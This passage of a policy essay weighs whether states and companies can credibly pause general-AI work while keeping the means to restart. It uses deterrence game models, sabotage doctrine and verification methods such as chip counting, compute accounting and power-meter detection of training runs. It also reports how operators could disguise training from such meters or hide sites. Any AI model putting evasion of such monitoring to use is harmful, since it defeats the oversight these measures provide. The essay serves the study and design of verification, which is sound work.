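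Fearon's essay supports the view that a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival building general AI first. To disarm such a state, the rival would have to destroy nearly all its submarines and mobile launchers at once, following a plan it could never test. To defend against a nuclear attack, the rival would have to stop bombs smuggled into its ports and missiles that change course unpredictably among large numbers of decoys. Fearon doubts that general AI could give any leader enough confidence to try. If he is right, a state with well-protected nuclear forces could build general AI late and still be safe from conquest. A state without such forces has no comparable protection unless an ally provides it.

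Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) disagree in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think a state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's case seems stronger for the first years, because factories and armies take time to change however clever the designs are. But he is judging systems that don't exist yet, and a government could reasonably refuse to stake its survival on his judgement.

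Leaders will act on whichever view they believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government in a scenario where general AI had arrived. Those who thought general AI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

A state can also prepare for a rival to build general AI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever develops general AI first. These measures would reduce the damage a rival's breakout could do to a restrained state while that state decided whether to resume work on general AI.

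### The numbers behind a credible restart

Gan models the decision as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can keep to the pause or advance. The possible outcomes have these values for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Unanswered breakout: it advances and the rival keeps waiting | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint: both pause | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance | 1.0 |
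| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Each value is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, multiplied by what the country would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1. Full strategic control is worth another 4, and the countries share it equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing general AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four values are therefore

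unanswered breakout = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

mutual restraint = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

contested race = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

waiting = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Compared with mutual restraint, a country that breaks out gains 0.7 if the other doesn't respond and loses 1.5 if it does. It does better to keep its promise if it puts the chance of a response above 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threat to respond therefore doesn't have to be certain, but the country making it must prefer restarting to waiting. Restarting recovers half of strategic control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60 per cent chance of surviving, so the gain is 1.2. The country also loses 0.6 to extra development spending and 0.2 to an extra 20 per cent risk to its survival. The gain exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the threat is credible.

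The assumption that the restarting country gets half of control matters a great deal. If it expects a share s and nothing else changes, restarting is worthwhile only when

0.6 × 4 × s > 0.8

This requires the share s to be more than one third. If s is a quarter, restarting is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the country would rather wait, and its rival is not deterred from breaking out. A leader that restarts from a stored model while it is still ahead might expect a share of half or more. A leader that kept only its chips could easily expect less than a third, because it would spend a year or two rebuilding while its rival advanced. The speed of a restart therefore affects deterrence even if the restarting country cannot finish first.

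The threat also weakens as general AI gets more dangerous. With the other inputs fixed, restarting stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 per cent. In Gan's simulated scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Half of control is then worth 0.4, less than the extra cost of development, so the leader would rather wait. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of pause, because safety research during that time makes a race more survivable. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day.

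A government that gives up general AI because it thinks the technology would probably kill everyone can't easily deter a rival by threatening to build it. If it sincerely believes this, it won't build general AI to punish a rival, and a less worried rival can take advantage of that. A government that stopped for milder reasons, such as jobs or public opinion, would make a more believable threat.

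Small stakes can also undermine the threat to answer a breakout. Suppose full control were worth 2.5 instead of 4, as it might be if Fearon is right about nuclear-armed states. By Gan's formulas, an unanswered breakout would be worth 2.0 and mutual restraint about 1.8, so a rival would still want to break out. But answering the breakout would be worth 0.55, slightly less than waiting. Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, so all these thresholds show only the direction of each input's effect.

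The game also leaves out what the rival might do to a country that restarts. Mueller observes that a state that already had general AI might attack others to preserve its advantage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of general AI as well as to deny them to rivals. Restarting would then be dangerous, because the country would be announcing its return to the race while its rival had better systems.

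### Threatening the rival's project

A restrained state could threaten to wreck a rival's project instead of matching it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would watch one another's AI programmes and sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. They might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Each state would hold back from making such a bid because it expected the others to sabotage it.

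Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage threatens to stop a dangerous system before it exists. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter AI research done entirely by AI systems, which they call intelligence recursion. They recommend agreed steps of escalation, talks about what would provoke sabotage, and inspections. They also advise states not to harden their data centres in ways that others would see as a serious escalation.

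Critics doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so a determined government might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. David Abecassis, a co-author of the plan by Scher and colleagues to halt general AI, made a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still be useful because the racing state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings.

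Even according to the reply, a state set on racing might go ahead. But the objection applies less to a state that is only hedging. If its data centres run profitable narrow systems, it keeps them by staying within its promise and may lose them otherwise, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being attacked. The more useful a state's narrow AI is, the more the threat of sabotage should restrain the state.

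Hendrycks and Khoja also compare their scheme to American pre-emption against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is discouraging for deterrence, because the prospect of attack did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether sabotage could match the reliability of nuclear retaliation when victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat does not depend on attribution, because a government can fear losing its project whoever the saboteur is. They are right about the racing state. But anonymity also makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, and Mueller warns that a state which expects to stay hidden is hard to deter by threats of retaliation. A trailing state may also accept damage to its own modest programme in order to damage a better one.

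The danger would increase if AI projects became harder to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats missile strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if laboratories learned to resist the milder methods, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. He was the leading advocate of virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, so he does not oppose unconventional deterrents in general.

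Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that sabotage would cause wars by arguing that the race itself creates the danger and that states would attack one another's projects with or without a doctrine. They may be right that states have a motive to attack, but announcing the threat wouldn't necessarily calm anyone, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work.

### Would data centres and stored weights be targets?

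Data centres are the obvious targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that data centres are so large, and give off so much heat, that developers can't easily put them underground. Mueller also lists laboratories, chip factories, power stations and the people who work on AI as targets. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could also attack without bombs, by blocking the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

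Stored weights are a poor target for bombs because the owner can keep copies in several places, and an attacker could never be sure of destroying them all. Destroying them would also achieve little if an open model almost as good was available for download. Weights are much more attractive to thieves, who would get a finished general model without training it. An attacker who wanted to remove a state's breakout capacity would aim at the compute needed to run the weights.

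In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. A data centre that forecasts the weather is clearly acceptable, but if its owner has also stored a general model, it could switch to forbidden work within days. A rival that waited for proof might be too late, so it might attack while the chips were still forecasting the weather. If the switch took six months, the rival would have time to try protests and sanctions first. Keeping a model ready to run makes the threat to resume work on general AI more credible, but it also gives a rival more reason to strike early.

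The risk of attack also depends on where the capacity is and who would defend it. Mueller thinks that crippling the large American AI industry from the air would take much more than a few small strikes, and that American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage an attempt. He says much the same of China. Both countries are more likely to face hacking, sabotage and attacks on individuals, which are too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. A smaller state that kept a large computing cluster without nuclear weapons or a strong ally would be easier to bomb.

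Protecting the capacity can make it look more threatening. Mueller points out that a state can't maximise both protection and the vulnerability that would reassure its rivals. Moving a cluster into a mountain would suggest that its owner expects to give rivals a reason to bomb it. Spare capacity in an allied country and better means of tracing cyberattacks would make an attack less attractive without threatening anyone. Deliberately leaving data centres exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of them and the industry has a lot of duplication.

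### How would anyone know that a rival was close?

Inspectors can measure a state's uranium, so its rivals have to guess mainly at its intentions, whereas with AI they would have to guess at its capability too.

Most proposals for watching AI programmes concentrate on chips and data centres, which outsiders can count. Arnold argues that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek said it had spent far less than American companies on comparable models, and partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

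A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then start a needless conflict. In another, the spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence without any response. A state may also publish false information to look less advanced than it is.

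An invented example shows how poor information encourages attacks. Suppose 100 states have large clusters and stored general models, and ten of them are secretly breaking out. A rival's intelligence service detects eight of the ten, but also wrongly accuses one in five of the 90 that are keeping their promise. That makes eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31 per cent are genuine. If missing a breakout would harm the rival five times as much as launching an attack, it does better on average by attacking whenever the chance of a real breakout is above 20 per cent. It would act on every alarm, although more than two thirds of its targets would have done nothing wrong. If the service wrongly accused only one in 50 of the innocent states, about 82 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

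Even an accurate comparison of two countries' best models can miss a change in how quickly the follower could catch up. In Gan's model, two countries under a pause stay the same distance apart in capability for 24 months, but because their compute keeps growing, the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.74.

Arnold also describes a spiral of mutual fear, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to misjudge it and strike first. Spying could reduce the uncertainty, but spies can also steal the methods they observe, so the target has reason to shut them out. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but see this as a problem in any race. They think inspections would help, and they expect intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Abecassis thinks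 it could take days or weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is visible when it happens, and a vague line is harder to respect when neither side can tell whether anyone has crossed it.

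Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in a publication with colleagues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before general AI arrives. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because states would share expectations about what was coming. If so, hedging has a drawback that its supporters seldom consider, since pausing programmes and storing models would prolong that period. Brundage's warning about corner-cutting is the reason to accept this drawback. Whether prolonging the uncertainty is better than racing depends largely on how much of the uncertainty inspections could remove.

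### Companies face other penalties

A company that keeps a general model in storage doesn't have to fear air strikes by its competitors. Mueller mentions the possibility of AI companies attacking one another, but a company that did so deliberately would risk prosecution and losing its customers. The usual risk of holding back is losing business. While Anthropic held back its new frontier models in November 2026, Google was releasing its own, and customers who switch suppliers may not come back.

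Losing customers also weakens the company's threat to return. Customers' payments fund the chips and salaries it needs for a restart, so a long pause can use up the capacity it was meant to preserve. Gan's one-third threshold is based on assumed values for countries and can't be applied exactly to companies, but similar reasoning applies. A firm that expects to win back only a small part of the market has little reason to spend heavily on re-entering it, and competitors can see that. In any case, "if you release, so will we" is a weak threat in an industry where everyone expects the others to release anyway.

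Theft is the closest thing a company faces to a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". The company must therefore keep paying to guard a stored model that earns nothing. Storing the weights offline would make theft harder, but the company would then need longer to restart.

Governments can change a company's capacity to build general AI in ways that no competitor can. A government could order the company to delete its weights, open its data centres to inspectors, or resume work on general AI for national defence. Competition law might also make it risky for companies to bargain with each other over what they will release. Whether a company keeps a promise to stay narrow therefore depends on its government as well as its managers.

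The promise might not protect the company from foreign states either. A government that feared American general AI would consider the country's laboratories together, and it might not believe that one of them had stopped. The company's chips would still be part of the compute the United States could use for a breakout.

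## Can rivals trust an actor that keeps the means?

A company that gives up general AI has to convince its customers and its own government that it is sincere, while a state has to convince its rivals, who have much more to lose if they trust it mistakenly. Volpe argued that the closer a state is to a bomb, the harder it is to believe its promise not to build one, and the same applies to general AI. Inspections could make the promise easier to believe, but only if inspectors could tell narrow work from general work and the state could let them in without too much risk.

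### The same chips for both

A cluster that trains protein models can also train a general model, so a rival has to guess what its owner intends to do. Nearly all technology has this problem to some degree, yet states have managed to limit some weapons while keeping the related civilian technology. To find out why, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe) compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. It rates each by its *distinguishability*, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and its *integration*, meaning how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, they learn about many other things in the process.

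A battleship looks very different from a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors, and governments relied on their intelligence services. Civilian and military enrichment plants look the same, but nuclear technology is separate from most other activities. Inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps to explain why states have let them in. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might disclose too much about American forces and civilian uses of space. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would reveal too much else. They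 found hardly any arms control agreements in this zone, and they expect AI to fall into it.

Their prediction concerns military and civilian AI, but narrow and general AI are just as hard to tell apart on most of their tests. They judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Narrow and general models run on the same chips, use much the same training methods and serve users from the same kind of data centre. A developer with a stored general model could convert within days. Outsiders can measure only the difference in size, since frontier general models take far more compute than most narrow ones.

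For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on behaviour instead of capabilities and watch for the effects of each other's actions. They accept that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. This is a serious drawback with breakout, because a state that secretly used a general model for AI research might show no outward effects until its next model was ready.

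### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even a state with nothing to hide may have good reason to keep inspectors out. Inspectors have to learn enough to catch cheating, but what they learn may also help their government win a war. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. By Coe and Vaynman's account, it did so because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. As a result, the world was never convinced that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses.

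Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount for time, the state that might arm keeps to a deal only if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a short spell of secret arming succeeds, G is what the cheat would gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the cheat could lose. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, given the model's assumption that everyone notices a finished weapon.

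With invented values of 60 for G, 10 for S, 1 for k and one in ten for λ, the right-hand side is 5. The bracket must then be at least one half, so the watching state has to detect at least 44 per cent of attempts. If spies and satellites catch only 20 per cent, the other state cheats. Inspectors might raise the figure to 60 per cent, which would be enough. But if the watching state also learned from the inspections how to attack successfully, it might gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, and would then break it.

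The formula also shows why a fast breakout is hard to police. If λ rises to one in five, the right-hand side becomes 11, which is more than the cheat could lose even if the other side detected every attempt. A stored general model has the same effect as a high λ.

Inspecting a data centre could expose its secrets. Inspectors who examined a training run closely enough to know its purpose could copy its methods and perhaps steal the weights. If they learned how the site gets its power and cooling, they would know how to sabotage it. The same chips may also be serving the armed forces. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft agreement. Storing general models increases the risk, because inspectors have to know where the weights are to confirm that they are still in storage, and that knowledge would help a rival steal them.

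### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared work is what the state claims, and that the state is doing no other large-scale work in known or hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Security features in the chips could log their activity, devices between the chips could intercept the data passing among them, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

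Governments would need relatively little preparation to start using the methods that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Some chips already have security features of the right general kind, but nobody has shown that these features would withstand a state that controls the chips and wants to cheat.

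#### Counting chips and hours

Counting chips is the least intrusive check. Scher and colleagues propose tracing existing chips through supply chain records, compulsory reporting and power use, tracking new ones from the factory, and banning groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Counting is practical because only a handful of companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. But a count measures only capacity, which a hedging state already admits to having.

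*Compute accounting* goes further by tracking what the chips have done. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, a data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities and let a verifier check its accuracy. The operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained to commit a violation.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, and Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million. If the operator could account for 90 per cent of the cluster's hours, the remaining 88 million would be too few to train such a model. But if training methods became three times as efficient over the following year, as they have in the past, 82 million hours would be enough. A site with 700,000 chips provides 6.1 billion hours a year, so its operator could hide a training run the size of Grok 4's in 4 per cent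 of them. Accounting therefore has to become more exact each year, and more exact at larger sites than at smaller ones.

#### Telling training from other work

When chips train a large model, they compute, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this cycle while the site also ran other work. In their simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute observations.

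Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked against the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way took 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. These results are encouraging, but they include no measurements from a real data centre.

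Better evidence comes from a test on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 samples of five seconds each. Their software identified training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 per cent. An inspector would need access to the hardware to use this method, and nobody has shown that it works on other kinds of chip.

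Neither method addresses the distinction between narrow and general AI, which a narrow-only promise depends on. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded language models and non-AI programs, so their test did not compare narrow AI with general AI. Kimpson and colleagues' meter detects a periodic schedule, and training a large protein or weather model would probably produce one too. An alarm would be evidence of cheating under an agreement that banned all large training runs, but only a reason to ask questions under one that allowed large narrow runs.

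#### Looking inside a run

To tell narrow work from general work, a verifier has to inspect what goes into a training run or the model that comes out. Training records would show the data, the code and the amount of compute. The verifier could repeat part of the run in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the result with the record. If the data consist of protein sequences and the result matches the record, the state has trained a protein model. The verifier could also test the finished model on tasks outside its field to see whether it can do general work.

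This check requires a state to hand over its methods and data, or to trust technology that lets a verifier examine them without learning them. Somebody would also have to build the trusted data centres. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Even a perfect re-run would not settle whether borderline systems, such as code-writing models, count as narrow.

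| Check | What it could show | What it would miss | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much compute a state has at known sites | Hidden chips, and the use of the known ones | Partly possible now |
| Power meters | Whether a cluster is probably training a model | The kind of model, and a stored model in ordinary use | Simulations and tests on one chip |
| Compute accounting | That too few unexplained hours remain for a large run | Small runs, and larger ones as methods improve | Proposal |
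| Training records and partial re-runs | That the declared data and code produced the declared model | Runs that the records omit | Proposal |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites, banned research and copied weights | Secrets that a small, loyal group keeps | Possible now, with unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other side's consent | Whatever the other side hides well | In use now |

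### Three things the checks would miss

The most obvious gap is a secret site. Spread over a whole year, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would need about 28,000 H100s and, by Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used, an average of 35 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same model would need about 9,400 chips and 12 megawatts after one year. After two years it would need about 3,100 chips and 4 megawatts, the size of an ordinary commercial data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, proposes inspecting suspected sites at 24 hours' notice.

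Research on algorithms is harder to find, because it needs few chips and leaves little physical trace. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI adds auditors inside selected organisations and asylum for people who report violations. It also warns that a member state could move forbidden research to a country outside the agreement. A promise to stop only training and deployment doesn't cover this research, so rivals would have no right to look for it.

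Copied weights are nearly impossible to find. A model that fits on an external hard drive could be in any office safe, so a state that deletes its general models can't prove that it kept no copy. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips to catch the model in use. Power monitoring designed to detect training would miss it, because the state would only be running a finished model, as it's allowed to do for weather forecasts. Switching on a stored model would therefore be both the quickest breakout and one of the hardest to detect. Detecting it would probably require chips or network devices that can confirm which model is running, which so far have only been proposed.

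### How much checking would be enough?

Inspections don't have to catch every cheat. In Gan's agreement game, whose payoffs make mutual restraint worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0, monitoring produces *findings*. A finding is true, public evidence that a country is secretly advancing. Findings arrive at random, at an average of m a month while somebody is cheating. If one arrives within the victim's response window of w months, the victim restarts and the cheat ends up in a race. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−m × w), so restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

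2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−m × w)

The 2.2 is the difference between an unanswered breakout and a race. Rearranging gives

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

and so the monitoring needed is 0.383 divided by the window in months.

The burden of monitoring also has to be small enough for both countries to accept. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan assumes that each finding per month lowers each country's payoff by 27 on the same scale. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The two limits are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

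With a 12-month window, monitoring that produces 0.0319 findings a month is just enough to deter a breakout. At that rate, a country that cheated could expect to go about 31 months before a finding, and the chance of one within the window is only 32 per cent. If a country broke out anyway, it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the highest rate either country would accept. Even at the highest rate they would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time.

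The agreement therefore protects a country only if its rival weighs the gamble roughly as the model assumes. A rival that cared more about winning would be harder to deter. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, the same formulas would give a minimum window of 8.9 months.

Gan also assumes a single detection rate, but a cheat can choose the route that inspectors watch least. Suppose meters and audits would catch 90 per cent of breakouts at declared sites, but intelligence agencies would find only 20 per cent of hidden sites. A cheat would use a hidden site, where the chance of discovery is below the 32 per cent needed to deter it. Better monitoring of declared sites would then not improve deterrence.

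### Why the agreement runs out

The window shrinks during Gan's pause because both countries keep adding compute while their models stay frozen, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring the longer the pause lasts.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
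| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, catch-up time is less than 6.89 months and the countries can't sustain the agreement. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but their cost would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

A promise to stay narrow would have to last far longer than that. Every data centre a state builds for protein models and weather forecasts shortens the warning its rivals would get. In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing compute would keep it at 12 months. In practice, better algorithms would shorten it too.

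Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The victim needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
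| The follower borrows 41 per cent of its progress instead of 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal compute and borrows nothing | never |

Cheaper monitoring extends the agreement the most. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, when the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Cheaper monitoring even allows an agreement with the follower that has equal compute, because its catch-up time of 4.4 months is longer than the 3.45 months then required. Joint safety research also helps, because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries.

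The restart times in the table are a problem for a hedger. Catch-up time is 12 months at best, and that window has to cover the restart as well as the 6.89 months. A country that needs more than about five months to restart therefore can't support the agreement even on its first day. An actor that kept its chips and team but no general model would need six to twelve months, which is too long. An actor with a stored model could restart in time, but that model would be very hard for inspectors to monitor.

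Under some of Gan's alternative assumptions, the agreement ends sooner. The main example fixes the leader's own response window at 12 months, but if that window shrank as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4. With the scenario's own risks, under which a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The game also leaves out false findings, which might lead a country to restart against a rival that had kept its word.

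The monitoring cost of 27 is assumed without evidence. It counts only resources, not the security cost that Coe and Vaynman describe, which could be the larger part for data centres. If the total rises above 47, an increase of about three quarters, the agreement is impossible from the start. A government that feared losing its model weights to inspectors could easily put the security cost higher than that increase.

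### Two latent rivals that let each other in

Argentina and Brazil built this kind of trust. In the 1970s and early 1980s both had military governments, and each secretly developed a way to enrich uranium. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil made a similar announcement in 1987. Each informed the other shortly before its public announcement.

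Argentina and Brazil began with gestures that committed them to little. In 1985 their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Sarney toured Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited a Brazilian one the following year. In 1991 they renounced nuclear explosives and set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They also signed an agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors work alongside ABACC's. Both later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because they kept enrichment, both retained some ability to build a bomb, but the inspections made it believable that they would not use it.

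Inspections still involved a trade-off between transparency and security. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying that it had to protect its technology. The agency settled for an arrangement that let it account for the uranium without seeing all of the machines. Compute accounting would similarly let a verifier check the total computation done without necessarily seeing how the models work.

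A latent state can also gain from being inspected. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack. A state that keeps general models in storage has the same interest in proving that it isn't using them.

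The leading AI powers, the United States and China, share some of the conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Each has one main rival to watch. Neither would gain much from a race that both might lose, and each can offer the other roughly the same access. They could also work toward an agreement in stages, as MIRI recommends for its own, with openness and confidence-building measures before binding commitments.

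The United States and China lack other conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Those two had settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979, and Brazil had been sympathetic to Argentina during the Falklands War. By 1985 both had civilian presidents who wanted closer ties and had reasons to rein in their armed forces. Inspections confirmed an improvement that had already begun, whereas the United States and China would need inspections to work while they still distrusted each other. Argentina and Brazil also had few nuclear plants, which were separate from the rest of the economy, and neither country was about to finish a weapon.

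The two neighbours also had time to build trust, because their nuclear programmes advanced slowly. Six years passed between the 1985 declaration and the creation of the joint agency. In Gan's main example, the whole agreement lasts just over a year and a half, so AI rivals would need working inspections before the pause began.

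## What could set off a sudden breakout, and which limits would slow one?

Two rivals can both want a pause to last and still race to break it. Thomas Schelling saw this danger in proposals to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2009 he imagined a world without bombs in which perhaps a dozen countries kept plans and trained crews for rebuilding them, and lists of plants to strike in other countries. In that world, every serious crisis would be a nuclear crisis, with the rush to rearm that Waltz had warned of. Even a government that wanted no bombs might start rebuilding for fear of being second.

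Supporters of virtual nuclear arsenals, such as Schell and Mazarr, reply that the same readiness to rebuild discourages any country from cheating first. A country that secretly rebuilt its bombs would take a great risk for a lead of a few weeks, because its rivals would soon rebuild theirs. The two sides agree about the preparations but disagree about whether a frightened government would wait to see what the others did.

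### How much suspicion a pause can survive

In Gan's agreement game, with enough monitoring, each country does best by keeping to the pause as long as it expects the other to. But if each expects the other to advance, neither gains by holding back, and inspections don't remove that possibility.

The payoffs show how much suspicion would tip a country from one outcome to the other. As before, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, a race 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. A breakout discovered in time ends in a race. Let q be the probability, in one government's view, that the other is already advancing. Let D be the chance of discovering a breakout in time, assumed to be the same for both. Keeping the promise is the better choice as long as

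q < (2.2 × D − 0.7) ÷ (1.8 × D − 0.3)

The table applies this to shorter and shorter windows for discovering a breakout, assuming the most monitoring that Gan's two countries would accept (0.0556 findings a month).

| Months into the pause | Chance of discovering a breakout in time | Suspicion at which a country breaks out itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 64% |
| 12 | 38% | 35% |
| 18 | 33% | 6% |

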